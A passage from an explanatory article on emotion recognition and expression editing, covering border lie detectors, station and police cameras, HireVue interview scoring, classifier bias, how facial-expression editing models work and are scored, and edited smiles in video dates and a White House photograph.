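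Those figures average nine tests, each with one truthful person and one liar, and individual results ranged from 10% to 100%. If each result is the share of a person's answers that the program classified correctly, a verdict based on the majority of answers would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases, wrong in three and tied in two. With so few cases, the true rate of correct verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 90%.

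The volunteers were also unbalanced, as the developers acknowledged and as The Intercept (2019) reported. Seven of the ten women were liars, compared with 10 of the 22 men. A program that called every woman a liar and every man honest would have been right about 19 of the 32 volunteers, or 59%, without knowing anything about deception. Sorting the published results by sex gives this:

| Who was tested | Number of tests | Average accuracy |
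|---|---|---|
| Truthful men | 8 | 80% |
| Truthful women | 1 | 38% |
| Lying men | 4 | 57% |
| Lying women | 5 | 87% |

The program did best on honest men and lying women, as it would if it had partly learned to label women as liars. The numbers are too small to establish this or rule it out.

A larger and better balanced sample could fix these problems, but the volunteers would still be lying because a researcher had asked them to, and they would lose nothing if the program caught them. Some honest travellers, meanwhile, have good reason to fear a border guard. If 1 traveller in 1,000 lies, a program with 75% accuracy would flag more than 300 honest travellers for every liar it caught. The developers also planned for the animated guard to change its attitude as the score changed. If a high score made the guard colder, an anxious traveller might become more anxious and score higher still.

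Other researchers have reached similar accuracy in the laboratory. Communications of the ACM describes work by Julia Hirschberg and her colleagues in which the best model combined speech with facial features and identified deception with 73% accuracy. So there may well be a modest signal in how people behave when they lie on request, and facial features may add something to speech. Nobody has shown that the same signal exists at a real border.

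It was hard to find out how the EU had justified the project. Researchers who asked for its documents received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out, according to The Intercept. Patrick Breyer, a German politician who later sat in the European Parliament, sued the agency that had funded the project. In 2021 the EU's General Court ruled that the agency had been wrong to refuse some of the documents outright, but accepted that commercial interests could justify withholding others. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023.

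### Passengers at British ticket barriers

Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began testing AI cameras at large stations in 2022. Most of the trial concerned trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) reports that the trial also included analysis of passengers' age, gender and emotions at some of its eight stations. The campaign group had obtained documents through a freedom of information request. Lancefield's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* (2024) reports that these documents included a plan to use the readings to "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

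Accounts of what happened conflict. A Network Rail spokesperson told Lancefield that no emotion analysis took place, and that the company had sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software only to estimate details such as gender and age range, and had since stopped doing so. According to Security Today, the chief executive of Purple Transform, a contractor on the trials, told WIRED that they had discontinued the emotion function during the tests and had stored no images while it was active. This implies that the function was active for a while. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator.

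Network Rail wanted averages over many people, which is a more promising use of emotion scores than judging one traveller. It would still have needed to show that the scores measured satisfaction with the station. Passengers at a ticket barrier are often looking for their tickets, and they might smile less because of rain, exams or a lost football match. The company could have tested this cheaply by asking some passengers how satisfied they were. Amazon tells customers in its Rekognition documentation that the emotion output describes how a face looks and that they shouldn't use it to determine anyone's inner state.

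### What police forces use

Most of the documented police use of emotion recognition is in China. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), a report by the human rights organisation Article 19, found that 27 Chinese companies marketed emotion recognition for public security, driving and schools. The same year, the general manager of one such company, Taigusys, told the Guardian that its systems were in about 300 prisons and detention centres and connected 60,000 cameras. A software engineer told the BBC that he had installed emotion detection cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where officers tried them on Uyghurs. The software displayed a pie chart with a red segment for a negative or anxious state of mind. He said officers put people in restraint chairs for the test, which would make most people anxious whether or not they had done anything wrong.

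These accounts rest on a seller's claims, marketing material and an anonymous witness, so they provide little evidence of how often officers act on the scores. They still describe a clear problem of construct validity. If a suspect's fear of the police raises the score, the score can't distinguish guilty people from innocent people who are frightened.

In Britain, officials have discussed emotion recognition more than the police are known to have used it. The Home Office reports in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) that ten police forces in England and Wales have used live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a list of wanted people but does not infer their emotions. The consultation asks whether a new law should also cover "inferential" technology, which infers people's emotions or actions from their bodies. Its examples are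 a polygraph used to look for lies, cameras that detect when someone has collapsed, and software that alerts a police station when a person repeatedly paces at a known suicide spot.

The suicide example is much easier to defend than an emotion score. The software detects a movement, the police have a specific prediction to check, and if the prediction is wrong, an officer has had a short conversation with someone who was not in danger. An operator could count the justified alerts but would find it harder to count the people in danger who stood still, so the police could overestimate how well the system works.

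Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) told the Home Office in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement* that the law should prohibit or refuse to authorise emotion detection and polygraph lie detection, because they lack scientific grounding. In interviews, they found police worryingly susceptible to "snake oil", with sellers repackaging ordinary language models as bespoke products without explaining how they work. They also report that police forces are exploring tools that search CCTV for particular clothes and objects. Big Brother Watch's *Submission to UK Government Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) calls inferential technologies "increasingly common", but the Home Office also uses that term for software that detects pacing and falls.

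In November 2026 the government promised that independent testers would check police technologies for bias by age, gender and race, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). A program that flagged people at random would pass that check, so someone also has to test whether the software does what the seller claims. William Webster oversees police use of these technologies as Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. According to his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), one question the government has left open is who will judge how well each application works. Oswald and colleagues want demonstrated reliability to be a condition of any use.

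General AI models make it easier for a police force to acquire emotion recognition without setting out to buy it. Police increasingly use these models to help analyse body camera footage, and an officer can ask one whether a driver seemed hostile as easily as whether he had a passenger. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one case in four the models couldn't identify basic details, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun. A viewer could check those details against the video but not whether the driver was hostile, so a wrong answer about hostility would be much harder to notice.

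### HireVue and the face in the job interview

HireVue lets employers collect applicants' video answers to preset questions and uses software to score the applicants. By early 2021 its platform had hosted more than 19 million interviews for over 700 customers, according to SHRM, an American human resources association. For several years the software scored applicants partly on facial movements, such as smiling and furrowing the brow.

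In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The complaint, *In re HireVue*, accuses the company of assessing job applicants with a secret algorithm and falsely denying that it used facial recognition. Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "facial recognition", which many people use only for software that identifies someone. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed to measure "cognitive ability", "psychological traits", "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes". EPIC called the tools unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

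Brendan Baker, who had applied for a job at the pharmacy chain CVS, sued it over a HireVue interview that he said involved software from Affectiva, an emotion recognition company. He argued that scoring applicants' integrity this way amounted to a lie detector test, which Massachusetts forbids employers to use. In 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to go ahead.

HireVue announced in January 2021, along with the results of an audit of its algorithms, that it had stopped analysing faces (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). The company told SHRM that it had already dropped the feature in March 2020, after its research showed that visual analysis added little once its analysis of language had improved. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also said that the feature wasn't worth the public concern it caused.

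Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, explained that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. If so, the face can be related to job performance and still be useless once an employer has the words. Suppose that a score for an applicant's words correlates with later performance at r₁ = 0.30, a score for the face correlates with it at r₂ = 0.10, and the two scores correlate with each other at r₁₂ = 0.30. These figures are invented. The share of the variation in performance that the two scores account for together is

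R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 × r₁ × r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

The words alone explain 9.00% of the variation, and adding the face raises this to 9.01%. Psychologists call this gain incremental validity, and it should matter more to an employer than whether faces predict anything.

Zuloaga also said that facial movements had correlated with job performance in certain customer-facing roles, where smiling might matter. This is the closest thing to a published finding that links facial scores to job performance, but it comes without a figure, a sample or a description of how employers measured performance. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics and former human resources executive, told SHRM that nobody had ever independently and scientifically validated facial analysis as a predictor of success in a job. The correlation is still plausible. A shop that wants its staff to smile at customers may reasonably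 want to know whether an applicant can smile at a camera. But that test would only measure movement, which is no reason to label the smile "happiness" or "emotional intelligence". Applicants who heard about the test could also pass it by smiling throughout.

HireVue now says it mainly assesses the content of people's answers, which it transcribes and analyses as text. In 2021 Parker said that the company didn't analyse accent or diction, while Zuloaga said that pauses and tone of voice were small factors in its models and under review for bias. Hickok thinks it is also a mistake to assume that intonation or word choice has a credible causal link to success at work. Analysing text avoids the dispute about faces, but errors in the transcript can affect the assessment. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who had sought a promotion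 at the software company Intuit. The complaint said that she had asked for human captioning for a HireVue interview and hadn't received it. HireVue's chief executive replied that Intuit hadn't used HireVue's AI assessment.

The technology is still available despite one company's withdrawal. The EU now bans most emotion recognition at work, but an employer elsewhere can download free software that scores personality from 15 seconds of video, or upload the interview to a general-purpose AI model and ask what the applicant is like.

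### Unequal errors

Emotion scores that are poor on average can also be worse for some groups than others. Lauren Rhue's *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018) tested two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on official portraits of 400 professional basketball players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree. Microsoft's software scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, though the difference disappeared as smiles widened. In one example from the paper, Face++ gave two players nearly equal smile scores, 48.7 and 48.1 out of 100, but put anger at 27% for Darren Collison, who is Black, and 0.13% for Gordon Hayward, who is white.

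Nobody asked the players what they felt, so the test can't show how often either system was wrong about an emotion. Comparing players with similar smiles avoids much of this problem, because Black players have no obvious reason to be angrier than white players while posing for a team photograph. Both systems have changed since 2018, and Microsoft said in 2022 that it would retire the emotion feature, so the sizes of these gaps apply only to the versions tested.

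In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (2021), Eugenia Kim and colleagues tested four commercial systems on pictures of young, middle-aged and older adults. In both 2019 and 2020, all four identified the intended expression most accurately in young adults and least accurately in older ones, with little or no difference between men and women. Disability can affect an earlier step, in which software locates facial landmarks. Babak Taati and colleagues found in 2019 that programs for this step did worse on older people with dementia than on healthy older people. If a program misplaces the corners of someone's mouth, any expression it reports may be wrong too.

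Even if software describes a face accurately, an employer could draw the wrong conclusion from it. Parkinson's disease can leave a face nearly still, and a person with facial paralysis may smile on one side. An applicant may also come from a culture that expects a serious face in an interview. Hickok says such physical and cultural differences make it hard to categorise an expression, let alone infer a trait from it.

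Small average differences between groups matter more when an organisation acts only on extreme scores, as a police force probably would. Suppose that anger scores follow a bell curve in two groups of equally calm people, and that the software scores one group higher by a modest 0.3 standard deviations. If officers stop anyone whose score would be in the top 5% of the first group, they will stop about 9% of the second. If they stop only those who would be in the top 1% of the first group, they will stop about 2.1% of the second, more than twice the rate. Testers who look only at the average error for each group could easily miss this.

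Testers also need a comparison that doesn't depend on the annotators, such as Rhue's matched smiles, because a program that has learned the annotators' biases will look accurate when tested against their labels.

### What sellers say in reply

Parker's main defence of automated interviews is consistency. HireVue's customers may interview thousands of people a day across hundreds of shops, and he says that people couldn't evaluate all of those interviews in the same way. He is probably right, since airport officers with the same training and the same list of signs referred passengers at very different rates. But an employer can get much of that consistency by asking every applicant the same questions, without scoring anyone's face. Consistency also makes a faulty score more harmful, because a program that marks down serious faces could turn people away from every shop in the chain, while a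 manager who dislikes them turns people away from only one.

Sellers also point out that human interviewers are biased, and critics tend to agree. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University who welcomed HireVue's decision to drop facial analysis, told SHRM that going back to screening applications by hand "would be ludicrous". This is a good argument for using some kind of software, but a weak one for software that learned about emotion from the judgements of a few human annotators, since it may have learned their biases as well. A fair test of the facial score would compare two hiring processes that differ only in whether they use it, and HireVue's own comparison apparently favoured dropping it.

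Companies sometimes offer an audit as reassurance. HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered only a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, and HireVue had already removed the facial component. A finding about fairness also doesn't show that a score predicts job performance.

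The most common reply is that the score is only one input. iBorderCtrl's developers called it a "human in the loop" system, in which software produces a risk score and guards make the final decision, according to Intelligent Automation Network's *Can You Trick an AI Lie Detector?*. Guards who can overrule the software will prevent some mistakes, but seeing "high risk" on a screen may lead them to read an ordinary fidget as guilt, and with a queue of travellers waiting, they have little time to work out why the software is wrong.

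Adding a useless input also makes a decision worse. Suppose an employer's existing assessment correlates with job performance at 0.40, and the employer gives equal weight to a facial score that is unrelated to both the assessment and performance. The combined score correlates with performance at only 0.40 ÷ √2, or 0.28.

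## How software changes a facial expression

Software can change a job applicant's face as well as score it. If someone opens the frame of the frowning applicant in an editing program and types "make her look sad", the word "sad" has to be translated into new positions for her brows, eyelids and mouth. Some editors base these positions on pictures that people have labelled "sad". Others require the user to name the movements or supply a video of someone else making them.

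### From a label to a face

*StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known early editor that works from emotion labels. Newer systems have overtaken it, but it shows the method clearly. StarGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator alters photographs, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish the altered ones from real ones. Earlier GAN editors needed a separate generator for every change, such as neutral to sad, so switching freely among eight expressions required 8 × 7 = 56 generators. StarGAN has a single generator, which takes the target expression as an input.

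One round of training goes like this:

1. The generator receives a photograph and a randomly chosen label, say "sad", and produces an altered picture.
2. The discriminator judges whether the picture is real and which label fits it best. It learns the labels from real photographs.
3. The generator takes its own altered picture and the original label, and tries to restore the photograph it started with.

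Training adjusts the generator to reduce a total loss:

L = L<sub>fake</sub> + L<sub>label</sub> + 10 × L<sub>restore</sub>

The first term is high when the discriminator detects the alteration, the second when the discriminator doesn't classify the altered picture as sad, and the third when the restored photograph differs from the original. The third term keeps the person recognisable, because a generator that had replaced the face with a stranger's couldn't easily restore the original.

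The definition of sadness comes from the labelled photographs, not from any of these terms. Here the photographs are from the Radboud Faces Database, in which 67 people posed eight expressions, looking in three directions, for cameras at three angles, giving 603 sad pictures. The applicant's new face would be some compromise among those 67 people's sad poses, fitted to her features. StarGAN has no input for how sad she should look or in what way, so a user can't ask for the face of someone trying not to cry at a funeral.

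### Setting the movements

Pumarola, Agudo and colleagues (2018), in *GANimation*, replaced the label with a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for the strength of each action unit. The generator produces two layers, a set of new colours C and a mask A, and combines them with the original photograph:

result = (1 − A) × C + A × original

Where the mask is 1, the original pixel stays, and where it is 0, a new one replaces it. The generator learns to put low values around the features that have to move, so hair, glasses and background stay unchanged. The second network estimates the action units in the result, and training penalises the squared difference between these and the requested ones.

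The team increased the intensity of one action unit at a time, in steps. At zero intensity, the program returned the picture unchanged, and changes to the brows did not affect the mouth. The program failed on some extreme expressions, leaving transparent patches, and it gave animals human-looking features.

GANimation has no input called "sad", so someone has to define a sad face, and the definitions differ. Compared with the sad face that emotion researchers have proposed, *Talking Head Generation via AU-Guided Landmark Prediction* (2025) omits the raised inner brows and adds tightened eyelids. PixelSmile, a 2026 system, describes sadness as "frowning with downcast eyes or tears", though no action unit produces tears.

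A user who picks one of these recipes reintroduces the stereotype, but in a form anyone can read and change. Asking only for slightly lower lip corners requires no theory of sadness, and the user can look at the picture to see whether the corners went down.

*MagicFace* (Wei, Varanka and colleagues, 2025) moved this approach to diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using a network trained to predict the noise added to pictures. MagicFace takes changes in action units instead of final values, so a user can edit the applicant's already lowered brows without measuring how far down they are. The team trained it on 30,000 pairs of video frames, each pair showing one person with two expressions. A program called LibreFace estimated the strength of 12 action units in every frame, and the team used the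 difference in strengths between the two frames as the editing instruction.

Even descriptions of specific facial movements need interpretation, because muscles affect one another. *A Novel FACS-Aligned Anatomical Text Description Paradigm for Fine-Grained Facial Behavior Synthesis* (2026) describes a dataset that covers 12 single action units and 26 combinations. The combinations needed their own descriptions because joining the single ones didn't capture the combined effect. Other editing systems use the parameters of a three-dimensional face model instead of words. The system in *ID-Consistent, Precise Expression Generation with Blendshape-Guided Diffusion* (Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou, 2025) can produce extreme and lopsided expressions this way, including ones that have no emotion word.

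### Copying someone else's performance

A user can also film an actor and transfer the actor's movements to the applicant's photograph. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LivePortrait*, describe a fast program for this, built at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. One network encodes the appearance of the photograph. Another finds 21 points on each face in three dimensions, and separates the person's basic face shape from head position and from the shifts due to expression. The program then works out where the applicant's points should go, bends her encoded appearance to fit, and turns the result into a picture. For the expression in frame i, the rule is

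her new expression = her expression in the photograph + (actor's expression in frame i − actor's expression in the first frame)

The program copies how the actor's face has changed since the first frame of the clip. If the actor looks miserable in the first frame and stays that way, the applicant's face won't change. If the actor starts with a relaxed face and then looks sad, the program adds that change to the applicant's existing frown.

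Guo and colleagues trained the system on 69 million video frames from about 18,900 people. It produces a frame in 12.8 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card, or about 78 frames a second. The team added separate corrections for the eyes and lips because differences between faces caused errors. For example, when the system copied the expression of a man with small, closed eyes onto a cartoon girl with large eyes, hers only half closed.

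This method uses no category for sadness and no list of movements, but somebody still had to decide how the actor should portray sadness. *Loki* (2026) reports that in recent diffusion systems some of the actor's identity appears in the output, and fine details of expression fade towards a generic face. To address this, it passes expression and identity to the model along separate paths.

### Asking in words

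The easiest method now is to type the request into a general image model, such as Google's Nano Banana Pro or OpenAI's GPT-Image. In the open models of this type, the photograph and the instruction both steer the removal of noise. At each step the program can predict the noise with the instruction and without it, then exaggerate the difference:

prediction = without + g × (with − without)

A higher g gives a stronger edit. For MagicFace, the best setting was usually between 1.5 and 3.5.

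An instruction to an image editor can name an emotion or describe facial movements. In *FED-Bench*, Xue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds on 18 editors with 747 film stills. The short instructions had the form "change the expression from neutral to happy". For the detailed ones, a language model compared each still with a reference edit and described how the facial muscles had moved. Weaker editors often needed the detailed instructions. FLUX-Kontext-Dev, for example, made about 35% of the expected change with the short instruction and 67% with the detailed one. But the three best editors, Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus, SeedDream 4.0 and FLUX.2 Pro, did slightly better with the short instructions. That may be because the image editor Nano Banana made the reference edits from the same short instructions, so matching its version of "happy" counted as success.

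Words handle degrees badly, and two teams have added sliders. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PixelSmile*, turn a neutral instruction and a sad one into lists of numbers, e<sub>neutral</sub> and e<sub>sad</sub>, and move between them:

e = e<sub>neutral</sub> + α × (e<sub>sad</sub> − e<sub>neutral</sub>)

An α of 0 leaves the face neutral, 1 gives the full expression, and a higher value exaggerates it. *Barycentric Guidance* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) lets the user set valence and arousal instead. The method places emotion words on a plane with valence and arousal as its axes, finds the three words whose triangle contains the target, and mixes the model's noise predictions for those words, giving closer words more weight. If "neutral" sat at (0, 0) and "sad" at (−0.6, −0.3), a target of (−0.4, −0.2) would be two-thirds sad and one-third neutral.

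The model still receives the word "sad" for that share of the mix, even though the numbers look more objective than a label. Most positions on the map are averages of the AffectNet annotators' ratings.

### Scoring an edit

Developers usually want to know whether the expression changed as requested, whether the person is still recognisable, and whether people like the result.

For recognisability, they run both pictures through face recognition software and measure how similar the two outputs are, with 1 meaning identical. The score rewards an editor for doing nothing. Xue and colleagues call this "lazy editing", and FLUX-Kontext-Dev, with its 35% of the expected change, had the highest identity score on the short instructions, 0.86. They therefore multiply three scores together, for fidelity, for alignment with the instruction, and for the size of the change. The last one is

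S = exp(−(R − 1)² ÷ (2 × 0.5²))

where R is the visible change to the face divided by the change in the reference edit. An R of 1 scores 1.00, an R of 0.35 scores 0.43, and a photograph returned untouched scores 0.14. R counts any visible change, so a new skin tone or different lighting would raise it too.

Real faces also score lower on identity similarity when their expression changes. Mannering and colleagues compared neutral pictures of 48 actors with pictures of the same actors showing weak, medium and strong emotion, and similarity fell steadily as the emotion got stronger. Hua and colleagues treat 0.6 to 0.7 as the natural range for a realistic change of expression. FID, a common measure of realism, has a similar bias. It compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and lower is better. When Mannering and colleagues compared photographs with a set of neutral ones, FID rose from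 8.4 for other neutral faces to 13.4 for a full range of expressions, although all the photographs were real.

Hua and colleagues tested leading editing tools in early 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the expressions in each result, and an edit counted as successful if the requested expression scored highest.

| Editor | Success, six basic expressions | Success, twelve expressions | Identity similarity |
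|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSmile | 86% | 60% | 0.65 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 84% | 62% | 0.71 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 80% | 63% | 0.51 |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 63% | 41% | 0.60 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 53% | 37% | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 45% | 29% | 0.69 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 45% | 33% | 0.41 |

The leading editors are closer than the ranking suggests. Every published figure for the six basic expressions is a multiple of 1/51, so the test probably had only 51 edits per editor, and PixelSmile beat Nano Banana Pro by 44 to 43. PixelSmile's advantage looks more solid on pairs of expressions that editors often mix up, such as fear and surprise. Its confusion rate was 5.5%, compared with 11% for GPT-Image and 18% for Nano Banana Pro.

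In October 2026 Mannering and colleagues reported that their edits of AffectNet faces typically missed the requested valence and arousal by 0.43 on scales from −1 to 1, according to software that estimates both. The older editor EmoStyle missed by 0.61. They also showed 66 people 50 pairs of edits. People judged the new method's edit more accurate in emotion in 40 pairs, but they judged EmoStyle's better at preserving identity in 41. The new method changed the faces about twice as much as EmoStyle did, which probably explains both results.

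Studies of expression editing seldom ask human raters what emotion they see. Choi and colleagues hired raters to judge changes of hair colour, gender and age, but used software to judge changes of expression. Hua's ten annotators ranked edits on smoothness and identity. Xue's three annotators compared edits on identity, size of change and overall quality. The combined FED-Bench score matched their overall preference 77% of the time, against 69% for the best single measure. The score is therefore useful for predicting which picture people will prefer, but it doesn't establish that they would see the intended emotion in it.

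*Edit the Shoot, Not the Shot* (2026) describes a test better suited to claims about facial movement, because raters can judge whether a brow was lowered without deciding what that means. Each rater saw the original portrait, one requested adjustment and one edited version, and chose "Completed", "Not completed" or "Can't tell". Ten people judged each of 308 adjustments by each of six methods, giving 18,480 answers.

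### When the judge learned from the same labels

In several of these studies, the judge of the expression comes from the same source as the lessons.

| Editor | What it learned expressions from | What judged its expressions |
|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | labels on the Radboud poses | a classifier trained on those labels |
| MagicFace | LibreFace's estimates of action units | LibreFace |
| PixelSmile | pictures by Nano Banana Pro, scored by Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |

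Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on 90% of the Radboud pictures, and it classified 99.55% of the rest correctly. It misclassified only 2.12% of StarGAN's edits, compared with 4% to 8% for older editors. They concluded that StarGAN made the most realistic expressions. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that StarGAN's sad faces resemble the Radboud sad faces in whatever respects the classifier uses. If the 67 people in the pictures had all posed sadness by sticking out their tongues, StarGAN would have learned to add tongues, and the classifier would have labeled those faces sad.

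The test is still useful. An editing program that fails it certainly has a fault, and the test is a reasonable way to choose between two versions of a program. But the score doesn't show whether the labels are right, because an error in the labels affects the editing program and the system that scores it in the same way.

More realistic edits can even get a lower score. In the studies that Durán and Fernández-Dols averaged, people usually didn't show even part of the predicted expression. A classifier might accept only faces that show at least part of it. If an editor drew sad people as they actually look, with each expression as common as it is in real life, that classifier would mark most of the edits as failures. It would accept close to 100% of the edits from an editor that put the same downturned mouth on everyone.

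Using the same software to label an editor's training images and to score its results is less worrying when the labels describe facial movements. If LibreFace mislabels a shadow as a lowered brow, MagicFace may learn to add shadows and score well for it, but a human FACS coder could look at the pictures and catch the mistake. A new group of viewers can check perceived emotion in the same way, preferably describing it in their own words. Nobody can check felt emotion this way, because there is no photograph of the applicant being sad at that interview to compare with the edited one.

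Describing a situation instead of naming an emotion doesn't solve the problem if the situations in the training data are guesses. *EmoteGPT* (2026) describes a system that generates a face from a description such as a person biting into spoiled food. To get training examples, its developers used GPT-4o to guess what people were doing from pictures of their faces. The system therefore learns which faces GPT-4o associates with spoiled food, whether or not the people pictured were eating any.

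### Whose sad face

Among the real people in Hua and colleagues' training pictures, 53.5% are young adults, women outnumber men, and most have light to medium skin. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance, but their main results are averages over all faces, which could hide poor performance on older people. Their scoring instructions for Gemini also contain conventions that don't generalize well. The instructions describe nervousness as "visible sweat drops", a cartoon convention, and list narrowed pupils as a sign of fear, although fright normally widens them.

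An emotion word can also change more than the expression. When Hua's team removed the part of the training that protects identity, PixelSmile altered people's hairstyles and skin texture to match the requested emotion. The word can affect even more when a program generates a person from scratch. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, drew men and women in a 51% to 48% split for "happy person" prompts and a 72% to 28% split for "sad person" prompts. There is no reason to expect newer models to have the same split.

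*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited 56,000 faces generated by four Western and four Chinese models, in six emotions and a neutral condition, using software to estimate each face's gender, race, age and attractiveness. These estimates can show whether a model makes its angry people older than its happy ones, but not whether it gives all its angry people the same expression. The second stereotype matters more for editing, and a coder could check for it by counting how often each action unit appears in 1,000 angry faces.

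None of the editor tests above compares viewers from different cultures. *Edit the Shoot, Not the Shot* recruited raters around the world, but only English speakers. The Himba herders who sorted pouts and scowls into the same piles might not see the applicant's edited pout as specifically sad, even if the editor passed every test in this section.

### What an editor can claim

If the applicant's lip corners are lower in the edited picture, the developer can truthfully say that the software lowered them. Even this claim describes only the picture. Software has to invent whatever the original doesn't show, as LivePortrait does when it opens a closed mouth and adds a tongue. The creases and teeth in an edit are therefore guesses about how her face would move.

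With a suitable test, the developer can also claim that viewers will tend to see sadness, as long as the developer states who the viewers were and how they answered. For example, the developer could report that "of 200 British adults who described the picture in their own words, 140 mentioned sadness" (the numbers are invented). That may be all an illustrator or film director needs. Mannering and colleagues can make cats and cartoon characters look sad by the same method, and nobody takes the edited picture of a cat as evidence of how the cat felt.

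The developer can't claim that the edited image shows how the applicant looks when she is sad, because the software has only one frame of her and bases everything it adds on other people's faces. She might go blank when sad, or talk faster, or smile. To learn how she looks when sad, a program would need recordings of her on many occasions, along with her own account of how she felt on each.

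## Edited expressions in news, film and advertising

If a news site published the frame of the job applicant with her frown changed to a smile, most viewers would conclude that the interview went well. The picture editor could argue that the edit hid little, because emotion scientists have found that a face is poor evidence of what a person feels, but most viewers don't know about those findings.

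Editing a person's expression can be harmful even if faces may not reveal feelings. If an edit adds a smile to a woman's face, viewers who doubt that faces reveal feelings would still wrongly believe that she smiled.

How far an edited expression misleads viewers who do not know about the edit depends on what they believe about faces, even if those beliefs are wrong. In the earlier illustration, 10% of applicants are angry, and 30% of the angry applicants and 5% of the others scowl. A real scowl therefore raises the probability that an applicant is angry from 10% to 40%. A scowl added by an editor should leave it at 10%, because the editor could have added it whatever the applicant felt. A viewer who knows the true rates but not about the edit will still put the probability at 40%. If that viewer instead believed that 90% of angry people scowl, the estimate would be 67%.

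Real photographs mislead people too. A photographer with 40 frames of a politician can publish the one in which he looks furious because he is halfway through a sneeze, which is a good reason to distrust single frames. But unlike an edited expression, this one did appear on the politician's face, and anyone with the other 39 frames can show how untypical it was.

The argument also doesn't imply that every edit is harmful. An edit does the most damage when viewers treat the face as evidence about a real person at a particular moment and something depends on what they conclude. News, film, advertising and family photographs differ on both points.

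### Edited smiles on video dates

The best evidence here that edited expressions affect people comes from speed dating. In Arias-Sarah, Bedoya and colleagues (2024), *Aligning the smiles of dating dyads causally increases attraction*, 31 single heterosexual people aged 20 to 27 went on 60 four-minute video dates, up to four each. Software reshaped each person's mouth in the video their partner saw, changing the smile by a constant amount throughout the date. People did not see their own edited faces. The software raised both smiles on some dates, lowered both on others, and raised one and lowered the other on the rest.

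The edits let the researchers separate cause from effect. In recordings of ordinary dates, a link between smiling and attraction doesn't show which came first, because people who like each other may smile more.

Before each date, participants looked at a photograph of the other person and rated on seven-point scales how much they would want to see the person again, how much the person would want to see them, how good the conversation would be, and how much the person was smiling. They answered the same questions after the date, and the researchers analysed the change.

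When the software raised a partner's smile, participants thought the partner was about a third of a point keener to see them again. They were most attracted to each other when the software raised both smiles. The difference from dates with mismatched edits was more than half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. They also rated conversations as better when the two edits matched, even if the software lowered both smiles.

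That last pair of results is odd, since nobody could see their own edited face. Suppose Anna is on a date with Ben, and the software raises the smile she sees on his face. Her attraction to him still depends on whether it also raises the smile he sees on hers, which could only affect her through something Ben does, and it is unclear what. Arias-Sarah and colleagues found no sign that people copied the edited smiles. Men's voices changed when the woman's smile had been raised, but women's voices didn't change in the same way.

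The edits had no statistically significant effect on how much participants said their partner had smiled, though a sample of 31 could easily miss a small difference. The edits seem to have changed people's conclusions about each other more than what people reported seeing. Afterwards the researchers asked three increasingly specific questions, the last after explaining that some participants had seen edited smiles, and concluded that nobody had consciously noticed the edits.

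The sample was small and not all the results were as predicted. The researchers had expected people to mimic the edited smiles, and were surprised that partners' expressions were most closely synchronised when the software had lowered both smiles. The study measured attraction, not which emotion people saw, so it supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a subtle edit to an expression can change how people judge someone without their noticing.

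Arias-Sarah and colleagues mention job interviews as another setting for such experiments. A video platform could make one applicant look slightly warmer and another slightly colder without the applicants or the interviewer knowing. The researchers call covert control of how people see each other the "most dystopic scenario". At the end of their own experiment, they told participants about the edits.

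### A news photograph

On 22 January 2026, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a service at a St Paul church where an official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong had a neutral expression. About half an hour later, the White House posted what looked like the same photograph on X, except that she was sobbing, with tears running down her face (CBS News, *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*). The caption called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots".

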